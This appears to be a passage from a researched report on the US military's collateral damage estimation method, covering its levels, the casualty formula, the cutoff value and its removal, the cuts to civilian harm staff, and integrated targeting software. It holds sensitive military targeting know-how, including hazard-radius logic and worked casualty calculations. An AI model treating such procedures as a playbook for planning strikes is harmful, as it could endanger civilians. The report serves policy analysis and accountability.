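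| 1 | One radius covering nearly every conventional US weapon | Nearly any conventional weapon |
| 2 | The largest radius for guided weapons with a single warhead, or for guided cluster weapons | Nearly any guided weapon of that type |
| 3 | The radius for a particular warhead and fuze | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | The radius for that warhead against a particular type of building | That warhead, usually with a delayed fuze and, in 2009, a set heading |
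| 5 | The casualty estimate against the cutoff value | The weapon and conditions used in the estimate |

#### Level 1: the target and its surroundings

The Joint Chiefs called Level 1 the most important and complex step. The analyst outlines the target, confirms that the rules of engagement allow attacking it, and looks for civilian objects within the largest radius. The 2009 rules required images less than 90 days old, or less than 180 if nothing suggested the area had changed.

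The Joint Staff slides divide protected objects into two categories. The first includes embassies, religious sites, hospitals, schools, refugee camps and dams. The second includes homes, hotels, markets and public utilities. It also includes any facility whose function is unknown, so analysts have to treat such facilities as civilian.

Involuntary human shields and shields whose status is unclear also count as civilians. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs treated people who deliberately shielded a target as taking part in the fighting and left them out of the estimate.

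Some targets need a casualty estimate even if no civilian building is nearby. These include *dual-use* facilities, which serve both military and civilian purposes, and targets that could release a toxic cloud, such as chemical plants. For the latter, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon office that handles weapons of mass destruction, models the cloud and supplies its own casualty figure.

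The 2009 rules also covered toxic sites near the target. Even if planners could keep the bomb's effects away from a fertilizer plant, the analyst had to request a model of what would happen if the bomb missed and hit the plant. The commander saw the result as a note, separate from the casualty total. Unlike the ordinary radii, this analysis treated a stray bomb as a specific event with its own consequences.

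#### Level 2: guided or unguided

At Level 2, the analyst checks whether the target is suitable for guided weapons in general, before anyone has picked a warhead. The analyst first measures the hazard area from the target's outline, which is quick. If that area includes anything civilian, the analyst measures from each aimpoint instead, which usually covers less ground.

Unguided weapons could not receive a low rating at this level. Under the 2009 procedure, planners compared the shortest side of the target with the typical error of the aircraft or gun. If that side was shorter than the error, they had to seriously consider using only guided weapons.

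A target with several aimpoints takes the most restrictive rating among them. If three aimpoints are rated low at Levels 2, 3 and 4 respectively, the whole target is rated "CDE Level 4 Low".

#### Level 3: the warhead and fuze

The analyst now measures the distance from each aimpoint to the nearest civilian object and compares it with the hazard radius for a particular warhead. If the radius does not exceed the distance, the rating is low.

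For many guided weapons, the tables give one radius for a bomb that explodes on the surface or in the air, where fragments are the main danger, and another for a bomb that buries itself before exploding, where the main danger is debris from the crater. The tables list warheads in order of radius, which helps a crew find a substitute if the approved one isn't available, since the substitute must have an equal or smaller radius.

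#### Level 4: nearby buildings

At Level 4, analysts consider what blast would do to the walls of nearby buildings. Bombs generally have to explode underground or inside the target to contain the fragments. The hazard radius depends on how well each type of building resists blast. If analysts can't identify the type, they use an average.

Before the commander sees a casualty estimate, analysts also choose whether to base it on the nearest building, the weakest one, or each building separately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged that this choice could alter the casualty figure at Level 5, since assuming weaker buildings may produce a higher estimate. They told analysts to be consistent and to brief the commander on their assumptions.

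The method includes five ways to reduce the danger:

- delaying the fuze;
- exploding the weapon in the air;
- choosing the direction of attack;
- taking account of objects that shield civilians;
- moving the aimpoint.

Some of these protect one group but put another at greater risk. An explosion in the air does less blast damage to buildings but spreads fragments more effectively over people outside. The Joint Chiefs still recommended air bursts for artillery at Level 4, assuming that civilians would have taken cover indoors.

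Each restriction can also make the attack less effective or more dangerous for the attackers. A delayed fuze may not produce the intended damage, and a required heading may take an aircraft over air defenses. Short had objected on similar grounds in 1999, when NATO limited the hours for bombing bridges. The 2009 method made the trade-off easier to see, because each higher level adds restrictions that the commander can accept or reject.

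#### What "low" promises

One chart in the Joint Staff slides marks casualties and structural damage as "NO" for Levels 1 to 4 and "YES" for Level 5. But the tables only keep the calculated risk outside the radius below a limit, and only if the weapon works as designed and planners know where civilians are. The title slide reads "General Counsel", so the audience probably included lawyers. Anyone who relied on the chart alone could easily have taken a low rating to mean that nobody would get hurt.

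### Level 5 and the casualty formula

Analysts reach Level 5 when they have tried the reasonable ways of reducing damage and some still looks unavoidable, or when the target automatically requires a casualty estimate. For each affected building or outdoor area, they calculate:

casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

To find the affected area, they multiply the building's length, width and number of floors by the fraction of the building inside the hazard area. They estimate that fraction in steps of 5 percentage points.

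The number of people comes from a population table. The public version is a blank form covering 26 kinds of places, from slum housing to stadiums. It has columns for day, night and "episodic" events, such as religious holidays. The regional commands were responsible for the figures and could use different tables for different parts of a country. By 2015 they were requesting tables from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center in Tennessee.

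If analysts have better information about a particular building, they should use it instead of the table. This information often comes from watching who enters and leaves, which the military calls *pattern of life*.

The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected area whom the strike is likely to injure or kill. It has only two possible values:

- **1.0** for outdoor areas, dual-use targets, and buildings with any part inside the inner half of the radius.
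- **0.25** for buildings that reach only into the outer half.

The Joint Staff slides illustrate this with a strike on a bridge near a soccer stadium, a restaurant and a garage. The stadium gets a factor of 1.0 because it is outdoors. One of the two buildings also gets 1.0 because it reaches the inner half of the radius, while the other gets 0.25.

The lower factor reflects the protection that walls give. The inner half of the radius covers only a quarter of the circle, but if one corner of a building crosses into it, the factor quadruples for the building's entire affected area. Because of this sharp boundary, a small change in the aimpoint can have a large effect on the estimate.

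Analysts add up the figures for all the affected places, include any human shields and any casualties from toxic or environmental hazards, and round up to the next whole number. The total covers injuries as well as deaths, so it is not a forecast of deaths alone.

Planners then compare the total with the *casualty cutoff value*, a number set in the rules of engagement. If the total is at or below the cutoff, the strike is rated "5 Low". If it is higher, the strike is rated "5 High" and needs approval from the defense secretary or the president, unless they have delegated that authority. Planners may therefore expect a strike rated "5 Low" to hurt civilians, though no more than the cutoff allows.

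### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the target is a militia headquarters between a school and an apartment block, and the cutoff value is 10.

The school has two floors of 100 by 50 feet, or 10,000 square feet in total. Half of that space is inside the hazard area, so the affected area is 5,000 square feet. One corner reaches the inner half of the radius, which makes the casualty factor 1.0.

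The apartment block has three floors of 80 by 50 feet, totaling 12,000 square feet. A quarter of that, 3,000 square feet, is inside the hazard area. The building reaches only the outer half of the radius, so its factor is 0.25.

The population table assumes that the school is full by day and empty at night, and that most residents of the apartments are out during the day:

| Place | Affected area (thousands of sq ft) | Casualty factor | People per thousand sq ft (day / night) | Casualties (day / night) |
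|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 5 | 1.0 | 8 / 0 | 40 / 0 |
| Apartments | 3 | 0.25 | 2 / 6 | 1.5 / 4.5 |
| Total, rounded up | | | | 42 / 5 |

The daytime estimate is more than eight times the nighttime one, although the bomb and the buildings are the same. The target is 5 High by day and 5 Low at night.

Now suppose that families displaced by the fighting have been sleeping in the school. If there are eight people per thousand square feet at night, the school adds 40 casualties and the nighttime total rises from 5 to 45. An analyst who used the standard table would still report 5. To catch this mistake, someone has to find out who is in the school, which more weapons tests would not show.

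A building's position within the radius can also change the estimate, even if the weapon and the number of people stay the same. Suppose the school is empty at night after all, but one corner of the apartment block turns out to be inside the inner half of the radius. The block's factor rises to 1.0, which raises the nighttime estimate from 5 to 18 and puts it over the cutoff.

Analysts can use their judgment to set the boundary between day and night according to local habits. If they lack the information, day runs from the start of morning twilight to the end of evening twilight, so a school would count as full at seven o'clock on a June evening.

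The result looks exact because it is a whole number. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned against portraying it as an expected "casualty count". But Level 5 requires analysts to compare it with a fixed cutoff, and in this example a difference of one estimated casualty could decide who has to approve the strike.

### What changed by 2015

For the 2015 version, the Joint Chiefs of Staff drew on operations in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya and on the campaign against the Islamic State group. They kept the five levels, the two risk limits and the basic casualty formula.

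They reworded the first question from whether "I" can positively identify the target to whether anyone has, explaining that identification was not primarily the collateral damage analyst's job. The analyst still has to confirm that someone has identified the target, and to stop if nobody has.

The 2015 rules could greatly reduce the estimate for a large dual-use building. In 2009, analysts counted everyone inside as a civilian casualty. From 2015, they could count only the people in the part within the Level 3 radius for fragments. If 400 people are spread evenly through a government complex and a quarter of it is inside that radius, the estimate falls from 400 to 100 with no change in the attack. The lower figure may well be more realistic, but it is also more likely to fall under the cutoff.

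The Joint Chiefs also simplified the work by dropping the Level 2 comparison between a target's size and an unguided weapon's error. They made the attack heading, or direction of attack, optional for guided weapons, even at Level 4, unless the choice of weapon required one. The method had already lost Bugsplat's irregular shapes. Analysts also no longer had to request a model of a bomb hitting a nearby toxic site by mistake if they could keep the weapon's planned effects away from the site, but they still had to warn the commander that it was there.

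Estimates could now include limits on timing. If the casualty figure was above the cutoff by day but not at night, the analyst could rate the target 5 Low and add "Night attack only". The militia headquarters in the worked example would get that restriction, and approval of the strike would then depend heavily on the assumption that the school is empty at night.

The 2015 version also has rules for moving targets. An analyst can draw the radius around each civilian building along a vehicle's likely route, instead of around the vehicle. A strike gets a low rating if the analyst is reasonably confident that the vehicle will be outside all of these circles when the weapon explodes. This is hard to predict because the vehicle may turn or speed up after the crew has fired.

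Commanders could authorize a *field* estimate for targets that appeared suddenly. Aircrew, artillery observers or the controllers who directed air strikes from the ground usually made these estimates and reported them aloud. The Joint Chiefs called this a "degraded mode" that could increase the risk, and advised commanders to make sure that field estimates used the standard tables and that at least one person in the approval chain was a certified analyst. Field estimates usually excluded Level 4, which had more detailed radii for nearby buildings.

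In 2009 the Joint Chiefs wrote that the method should not be the sole reason to delay a strike on a time-sensitive target. In 2015 they extended this warning to any "legal military target".

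## The casualty cutoff value and who had to deliberate

A strike whose casualty estimate exceeds the *casualty cutoff value* needs approval from someone more senior. The military calls this number the noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value, or NCV. From the early 2000s until 2018, such cutoffs helped determine which strikes senior officials reviewed and which they left to commanders in the field.

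### A rule about who decides

In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the cutoff the "primary decision aid" at Level 5. Each operation has its own rules of engagement and can have its own cutoff, so who decides on the same strike can differ between operations. If analysts expect eight casualties, a field commander can approve the strike where the cutoff is 10 but has to refer it where the cutoff is 5.

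The defense secretary or the president normally set the casualty cutoff value. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff let regional commanders set their own if Washington had not set one. A commander who set the value could influence which of his strikes Washington reviewed.

Proportionality is a separate test from the cutoff. Two hypothetical strikes under a cutoff of 10 show the difference. In the first, the target is a lone sentry, and the analyst expects eight civilian casualties. The local commander has the authority to approve the strike, but eight civilian casualties may well be excessive for one sentry, which would make the attack unlawful. In the second, the target is a missile launcher about to fire on a city, and the analyst expects 14 civilian casualties. That strike has to go up the chain of command, but it is probably lawful.

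A strike under the cutoff can also break another rule. If the attackers could have waited ten minutes for a bus to leave without harming the mission, but didn't, they have failed to take a feasible precaution. And if the building isn't a military target, the attack is unlawful however low the estimate.

The Joint Chiefs accepted this distinction. In 2009 and 2015 they wrote that the method could include policy limits stricter than the law of war, and that it neither increased nor reduced anyone's legal obligations. But their 2009 checklist for analysts has a yes-or-no box for whether the estimate is within the cutoff and none for whether the harm would be excessive, so an analyst could fill it in correctly before anyone had weighed the harm against the military gain.

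The cutoff did not cover every attack. Analysts did not have to make estimates for tank guns, machine guns or most aircraft guns. The Joint Chiefs wrote that the method did not limit the right of self-defense, including for troops already in contact with the enemy. Some strikes with low estimates still needed senior approval, for instance if the weapon's effects might cross a border.

### Thirty casualties in 2003

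During the invasion of Iraq, the cutoff was thirty expected civilian casualties, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to personally authorize any target with a higher estimate. According to a senior CENTCOM official cited in the ICRC's *Conduct of the air war*, an extract from Human Rights Watch's *Off Target*, the command listed 24 to 28 targets with high estimates, all directly related to the command and control of Iraqi forces. Staff briefed the list up the chain to President George W. Bush, who was told each target's purpose and how many civilian casualties to expect even under the best conditions. US forces hit twenty of the targets.

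That is 71 to 83 percent of the list. It isn't quite an approval rate, because the official did not say why the other four to eight were not attacked. Bush may have refused them, or commanders may no longer have needed to hit them. The official also did not say whether every target on the list was above thirty.

Planners had already done most of the sorting before any targets reached the president. The official said that the review of high-damage targets began with more than 11,000 aimpoints. Planners rejected many of them and found ways to reduce the damage at many others. The 28 targets can't be calculated as a share of the 11,000 aimpoints, because one target can have several aimpoints.

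The limit gave those planners a reason to lower their estimates. A planner could lower an estimate from 35 to 25 by using a delayed fuze, which would make the strike safer, or by assuming that more of the neighbors would be out, which would leave the danger unchanged. Either way, the strike would no longer need Rumsfeld's approval, and someone who received only the final number couldn't tell which method the planner had used.

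The limit also applied to each strike separately, so it did not prompt senior officials to ask whether the strikes as a whole were working. Human Rights Watch investigated four attacks on Iraqi leaders in detail and found that each had killed between 1 and about 18 civilians. If the number of injured was also fairly low, even a perfect estimate might have put each attack under thirty casualties. Fifty such strikes at the limit could have caused 1,500 casualties without any of them needing Rumsfeld's authorization under this rule.

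Fleeting targets went through a faster review. Stanley McChrystal said that a lawyer still looked at them, and that they fell within "pre-thought out criteria". Officials had done part of the deliberating before the target appeared. A cutoff works similarly, since senior officials decide in advance how much expected harm to leave to their subordinates' judgment.

### Why commanders wanted a number

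Defense Daily traces these limits to 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan. Peter Gersten, then an Air Force major, headed the operations cell for the Predator drones. He said a Predator found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, walking out of a house in Kandahar to his car. Lt. Gen. Chuck Wald, who commanded the air forces, wanted to fire. A lawyer at CENTCOM's headquarters in Florida objected that the four people around Omar were civilians. Gersten said they were bodyguards, and was told he couldn't prove it. Omar drove away and the crew lost him.

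Several months later, CENTCOM held a conference to agree on casualty cutoffs in advance. According to Gersten, the cutoffs were mainly meant to answer lawyers and other "second guessers". In his example, a general with a cutoff of six who sees four people near the target can go ahead.

In the argument over Omar, the officers and the lawyer disagreed about whether the four people were civilians. A cutoff of 6 would have made the decision quicker. Four civilians would have been within that limit, so Wald could have approved the strike without settling who the people were.

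Gersten thought the drone had created the demand for a numerical cutoff. Before 2001, he said, commanders and sometimes individual pilots or tank crews judged proportionality for themselves. The Predator's video let people thousands of miles away watch the same target, and the drone could circle long enough for them to object. This is one participant's memory, and he plainly thinks the lawyer was wrong. But if he is right about the conference, the cutoff began partly as a way to shorten deliberation.

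### From Dahlgren's scientists to certified analysts

Bugsplat had moved much of the estimating from Dahlgren's specialists to planning staffs, and by 2009 analysts who had passed the 40-hour course did the work. Analysts who went twelve months without making an estimate had to certify again. The Joint Staff kept a central register of trained analysts.

The course has stayed about the same length. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) sets out five days of training, with 18.5 hours of lectures and 12 hours of practical exercises. Preparation, reading and tests bring the total to about 40 hours. Students must score at least 80 percent on both a practical and a written exam, and anyone who fails either has to repeat the whole course. Schools run by the US services, two regional commands, NATO and four allied countries teach from the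 same material.

Students spend only one hour on software. The lesson comes after both exams and is not tested, because some of the schools have limited software. Students therefore have to show that they can work from the tables before they see a program do the work, which should help them notice an absurd result. But an hour is too short to learn where a program tends to go wrong, so the commands have to teach that. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs already required commands to check that analysts were proficient with their tools.

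The analyst supplies only part of what a commander needs. A weaponeer chooses the weapon, fuze and aimpoint, intelligence staff study the target and the buildings around it, and a lawyer gives legal advice. The commander then weighs the expected harm against the military advantage, or passes the decision to a higher authority. Students on the 2026 course get 90 minutes on weaponeering, enough to see how it connects with their own job but not to do it themselves.

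In 2015 the Joint Chiefs narrowed the analyst's role further by making positive identification mainly the responsibility of others. Regional commands had to set the procedures for it, and the target had to be identified during its development and again before the attack. The change was reasonable, since an analyst with five days of training in measuring hazard areas has no special ability to work out who is in a house.

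The person calculating the casualties may know little about how reliable the target's identification is. Analysts count civilians in nearby buildings and in targets with a partly civilian use, but not people inside a building identified as purely military. If the identification is wrong and a family of ten lives there, they are not counted. The total may then stay well below the cutoff that would send the strike to a more senior commander.

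### The campaign against Islamic State

For much of the Obama administration's campaign in Iraq and Syria, the cutoff for most targets was zero. Defense Daily reports that the government relaxed the rules of engagement at the end of 2016. Cutoffs also varied with the target. Gersten, who had become a deputy commander of the task force fighting Islamic State, said a low-level enemy commander typically had a cutoff of zero, while Osama bin Laden would have had 30.

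Cutoffs that rise with a target's importance resemble proportionality judgments made in advance. They reflect who the target is but leave out much about the particular strike, such as whether the attackers could wait until the target was alone.

A cutoff of zero was very strict at Level 5 because analysts round the total up to the next whole number. The estimate for almost any strike expected to affect an occupied building would exceed it. For example, a strike might affect 1,000 square feet of an apartment block in the outer half of the hazard radius. If the population table gives 0.4 people for that area and the casualty factor is 0.25, the estimate is 0.1 casualties, which is rounded up to 1.

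Even with a cutoff of zero, a commander could still carry out strikes expected to exceed it, but had to ask for approval first. Strikes within the cutoff could also hurt people, because those rated low at Levels 1 to 4 normally needed no casualty estimate, and analysts did not count people walking or driving past unless they had good information about them.

Gersten said that if he expected to need a cutoff of 14 or 15, he would go to his superior, Lt. Gen. Sean MacFarland, who eventually told him to stop calling and to contact CENTCOM instead. Gersten then woke CENTCOM's commander, Gen. Lloyd Austin, in the middle of the night. The decision had formally gone up to a four-star general, but Gersten said that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best.

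These calls were not necessarily a formality. Gersten knew he would have to wake Austin, and he may have called only about strikes he was ready to defend. The effect of the rule is hard to judge because his account covers only the calls he made, not the strikes he dropped or changed to avoid calling. He also said that proper discussion of a target took hours when there was time for it, so the midnight calls were not the only kind of review.

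A referral also depends on what the people involved know. On 17 March 2017, a US aircraft dropped a roughly 500-pound bomb on a building in west Mosul to kill two snipers. It set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Brig. Gen. John Richardson, who had the authority to approve the strike, did not know the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that Richardson would not have approved it if he had known. A low cutoff is little help if nobody has counted the people in the building. The 2015 method also left out secondary explosions like the one in Mosul.

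### The end of the cutoff and the argument over it

The Pentagon stopped using cutoff values in 2018 and removed them from version C of the joint instruction. It described the removal as one of the lessons of the campaign against Islamic State. Its spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that "we did not find them to be either effective or useful". He did not say how the department had measured this. Version C is classified, so the public can't see what, if anything, replaced the cutoff for separating a "5 Low" strike from a "5 High" one.

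Sarah Holewinski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, thought that removing the cutoff was a mistake. She had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights from 2016 to 2018. She argued that a cutoff forces people entering a new theater of war to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable, and that without one, or something like it, they can avoid the conversation. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian harm, added that people who run air campaigns are often too far removed from the population below, and that a number makes them think about the civilians there.

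Retired Lt. Gen. David Deptula, who had directed the air operations center early in the Afghan war, replied that such discussions do harm. He said that a cutoff of zero is far stricter than international law and lengthens wars, giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Deptula has identified a real omission, because analysts do not include these later victims in a collateral damage estimate. To show that the policy harmed civilians overall, however, he would need evidence that quicker strikes shortened the war enough to save more people than they killed. His argument also depends on how long the approvals took, and Gersten's calls to Austin, at least, seem to have been short.

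Gersten had a different complaint. He thought commanders spend their careers learning to make these judgments and have to live with the results, and that a fixed number can't allow for the confusion of war. Yet his own calls show that commanders could exceed the cutoff when they thought a strike was justified, though he had to ask first.

Others worry about strikes below the cutoff, because a commander may treat the number as an allowance. If the cutoff is 5, a commander can locally approve ten strikes with an estimate of 5 each, for a total of fifty expected casualties, but must send a single strike with an estimate of 6 to a higher authority. Gersten's story about the conference supports this worry, because he described the number as a signal for lawyers to stand down. Woods defended cutoffs but said that high ones give commanders more latitude and increase the risk of harm "getting out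 of control".

A defender can answer, correctly as a matter of law, that commanders who treat the cutoff as permission have misread their orders, since they still have to judge proportionality for every strike. But under pressure, a staff has a number to check and may have no form for the rest of that judgment. Setting a lower number is probably a better answer. A cutoff of zero leaves hardly any allowance to use up, so the main objection becomes delay, whereas a cutoff of thirty delays few strikes but leaves a large allowance. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how high to set the cutoff, and less about whether to have one.

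Woods said there was "strong evidence" that civilians fare better when the cutoff is lower. That is plausible, but cutoffs don't vary at random. Governments may relax them when the fighting moves into crowded cities, as in Mosul, where more civilians would probably die whatever the cutoff.

Removing the cutoff leaves the judgment to commanders, with no fixed point at which they have to consult somebody else. They may still approve harm too easily. This may work well with a careful commander and a staff who speak up, but it removes one of the checks on a less careful commander. A more basic objection to the cutoff was that nobody had shown the estimates to be accurate enough to compare with it. Marc Garlasco, the former targeting chief, said that this was part of why the cutoff "served little purpose".

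### The civilian harm staff, 2022 to 2026

Garlasco told Defense Daily that a wider practice called civilian harm mitigation had replaced the cutoff. Forces train to avoid harming civilians, plan with a specialist team, track casualties, investigate them, make amends, and use what they have learned in the next round of training. This is supposed to give whoever decides on a strike better information and colleagues whose job is to raise the subject of civilian harm, but it doesn't automatically send the decision to a more senior commander.

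Austin, by then defense secretary, was considering a department-wide instruction on civilian harm. Holewinski expected it to deal mostly with investigations and payments to victims, which come too late to protect anyone from the strike. The Pentagon had authorized $3 million a year for such payments but had paid out nothing the year before.

The Pentagon's 2022 strategy went further than she had feared. It called for closer analysis of the risks before an attack and real-time mapping of where civilians were (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). That would have improved the count of people in a building, a weak part of the casualty estimate that often comes from a standard table.

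The Pentagon set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2023. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the center. In January 2025 the center had 40 staff and expected to be fully operational by the end of the year. It had given basic training to 212 people from regional commands, intelligence agencies, the State Department and elsewhere. By the end of 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it had nine staff, seven civilians and two members of the military. Two defense officials told Turse that the number was unchanged in July 2026.

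The center also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant may help the nine remaining staff get through more paperwork, but officials told Turse that the staff are barred from investigating major incidents, including the February 2026 attack on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Wes Bryant, the center's former chief of harm assessments, said that it now has "little to no influence" on operations. He believes that the department kept a remnant so that it could claim to be following the law. The department pushed Bryant out in the cuts, but the staffing figures come from the Pentagon's own report.

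More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam that the Trump administration had also lowered the level of authorization needed for lethal force and widened the categories of targets. The lower authorization level let people below senior officials make more of the decisions that the cutoff had sometimes sent up to those officials.

The military continued to teach people to forecast civilian harm while it cut most of the staff at its main center for preventing and studying that harm. The Joint Staff issued version E of its instruction on the estimation method on 31 July 2024, and the Joint Targeting School was still training analysts under that instruction in 2026.

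CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives the Pentagon's count for 2025, which excludes deaths from its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The school attack in Minab alone killed about as many people. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced the harm. They may be right, since the policies aimed to locate civilians before an attack. But we can't tell from the totals how much difference the policies would have made, because the totals also depend on how many strikes the United States carried out and where.

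Members of Congress accused Hegseth of having "defunded, impeded" the work and warned that the administration might be breaking the law (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). In August, ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reported that senior commanders had advised him to keep the program and that the department was considering restoring part of it. The following month, a multinational group on protecting civilians in combat met at NATO headquarters in Belgium. The United States had helped found the group but sent no delegation (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

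## From drawing aid to integrated targeting software

While the Pentagon was cutting the staff who studied civilian harm, it kept developing the software that forecasts it. By 2025 the collateral damage estimate had become one step in a larger program that also fixes the target's coordinates, helps planners choose a weapon and produces the graphics that commanders see. Officials call this work increasingly automated, but people use that word for three different jobs:

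| Kind of automation | What the user gets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | A hazard area drawn on an image, and the arithmetic of the estimate | FAST-CD, JADOCS, DCiDE |
| Detection | Civilian buildings or people near the target | Two tools from the data company Palantir |
| Recommendation | A suggested target, weapon or order of attack | An AI tool that the Air Force tested in 2025 |

Suppose a family has moved into a disused shop next to a weapons depot. If the analyst has entered the shop as empty, a program that only calculates can correctly show the shop inside the hazard area and still estimate zero civilian casualties. Detection software might find the family in recent video. Recommendation software might propose a smaller bomb or a different target, but it can't account for the family if they are missing from its data.

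The military's official estimation tools mostly calculate.

### From FAST-CD and JADOCS to DCiDE

FAST-CD and JADOCS, the two tools the Joint Chiefs authorized in 2009, both did calculations. Their successor is the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation tool (DCiDE). The Digital Precision Strike Suite came from the Navy's weapons laboratory at China Lake, California. *Arming the Fleet*, the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's history of the laboratory up to 2011, describes the suite as laptop software for finding coordinates. It matched a live picture of a target with stored imagery and gave the latitude, longitude and elevation of any part of the target in less than a minute. Special operations troops used one version extensively in Iraq and Afghanistan. The suite was therefore originally meant to help a weapon hit the right point, and the laboratory's entry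 on it does not mention collateral damage estimation.

The Pentagon does not seem to have published the date it fielded DCiDE. It was not on the authorized list in February 2009. By 2019 an Air Force document stated that "the joint community has mandated use" of DCiDE for analyzing collateral damage from weapons that do physical damage, Defense Daily reported. DCiDE therefore probably replaced both FAST-CD and the JADOCS wizard between those dates.

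According to DOT&E, the JTCG/ME first uses detailed simulations to predict weapon effects, such as the speed and weight of debris from a building. It then builds simpler, faster models for DCiDE to use. DCiDE also works out how far friendly troops should stay from an explosion.

The joint methodology had lost detail by replacing FAST-CD's irregular shapes with circles. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff restored some of it by allowing analysts to use approved software to estimate how much walls, buildings or terrain would shield civilians, and to adjust the casualty estimate accordingly. They warned that ordinary line-of-sight software might misrepresent the effects of a weapon and its fuze. For example, a program that checks only whether a wall stands between two points may not account for the danger from a bomb that explodes above the wall.

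The software did not replace the analyst. US Central Command told Defense Daily that the methodology was not "an algorithm or computer program", and that tools like DCiDE needed direct input from trained analysts. The software calculates from what the analyst enters, so the quality of the estimate depends on that input.

### Five steps in one program

The Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine (DIEE) combines DCiDE with the other tools that planners need to prepare a target. It is also part of the China Lake suite, according to a Navy contract notice seeking instructors for US and allied forces, reproduced in G2Xchange's *DPSS Training Services*. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that DIEE had incorporated the "former" DCiDE and made estimation more streamlined and automated. "Former" is a little misleading, because DOT&E, in its report on fiscal year 2025, still names DCiDE as the estimation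 tool inside DIEE.

In that report, the work has five steps:

1. **Locate the target.** The user finds the target on imagery and records what it is.
2. **Choose the weapon.** The JMEM Weaponeering System uses the same kinds of data as the old munitions manuals. It estimates the aimpoint, the delivery conditions and the number of weapons needed for the effect that the commander wants.
3. **Fix the coordinates.** The user measures the exact position of the aimpoint in three dimensions, which targeteers call *mensuration*.
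4. **Estimate the collateral damage.** The user runs DCiDE for the chosen weapon and aimpoint.
5. **Produce the graphics.** DIEE makes the annotated images and sends them to the appropriate databases.

Mensuration includes height because a satellite-guided bomb flies to a point in space. If the recorded point is 10 meters too high, a bomb descending at 45 degrees lands 10 meters too far, and one descending at 60 degrees lands about 6 meters too far. The standard hazard radii assume that planners have precise coordinates, so careful work at the third step makes the radius at the fourth more reliable. But planners can have precise coordinates and still be wrong about who is in the building, as the failed strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 showed.

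Planners may have to repeat some steps. If a school lies inside the hazard area, for example, they can try a smaller bomb or a different aimpoint, measure the new coordinates and run DCiDE again. Bugsplat had made it quick to test such changes, and DIEE should also reduce the time it takes to update the rest of the paperwork.

DIEE comes closest to making a recommendation in the weaponeering step, where it calculates how many weapons to use and where to aim them after the user has chosen the target and the desired effect. DOT&E does not describe DIEE as choosing or ranking targets.

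### Which handoffs disappear

When separate programs do the five steps, somebody has to move the results from each one to the next. The person who outlines the target gives the outline to a weaponeer, who passes an aimpoint to whoever measures its coordinates. The collateral damage analyst then needs the coordinates, the weapon and the fuze setting, and whoever prepares the graphics needs all of these plus the estimate. A single program can carry the data through all five steps, so nobody has to retype a coordinate or redraw an outline.

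If the weapon and the collateral damage estimate are in the same file, a change of weapon can prompt a new estimate. This could prevent a problem from the Kosovo campaign, when staff compared the strike list with the approvals line by line to catch bombs that someone had changed.

However, an early mistake can also carry through all five steps. If the first user outlines the wrong building, the weapon, coordinates, estimate and graphics will match one another but will all be for the wrong building. A separate specialist re-entering the data might have noticed the mistake, although retyping is a poor safety check because it introduces errors of its own.

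A single program can still have several operators. DOT&E says the Pentagon wants to "enable federation of target development", which means dividing the work on a target among several organizations. Integrated software may therefore eliminate handoffs between programs, but the work may pass between organizations more often. The analyst, the weaponeer and the lawyer can all still give their views if commands keep them in the process and give them time.

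Joining the programs has also taken longer than the descriptions suggest. DOT&E described the steps as seamless in its fiscal year 2022 report, but the weaponeering software was then still a separate program that exchanged data with DIEE. The versions of DIEE fielded in fiscal year 2025 were the first with built-in weaponeering, in what was called a "first iteration."

### The 2025 versions and "targeting at scale"

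The new versions, Tactical DIEE 3.0.1 and 3.1, let users measure coordinates on three-dimensional imagery without the extra hardware that had been a problem in earlier versions. The JTCG/ME also updated DCiDE to match version E of the Joint Staff's instruction.

Version E dates from 31 July 2024, and the 2025 fiscal year ran from October 2024 to September 2025, so the software was updated to match between two and fourteen months after the rules changed. The Joint Staff is supposed to keep policy, training and software consistent with each other. A delay matters little if the changes are minor, but the contents of version E are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether analysts spent those months working around an outdated program.

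The JTCG/ME was also developing Enterprise DIEE, a cloud-based version, and planned to release parts of it during fiscal year 2026. It would connect to the systems the services use in the earlier stages of preparing a target, and would help assess strikes afterward.

A separate web application called WARPATH, short for Workflow Application for Recording Production and Targeting History, tracks targeting work. It began in fiscal year 2023 to show targeting staffs and their leaders what others were producing, through dashboards and notifications, which should keep two offices from preparing the same target. It also makes moving many targets through the process at once easier. WARPATH exchanges data with DIEE but does not estimate damage, look for civilians or recommend strikes.

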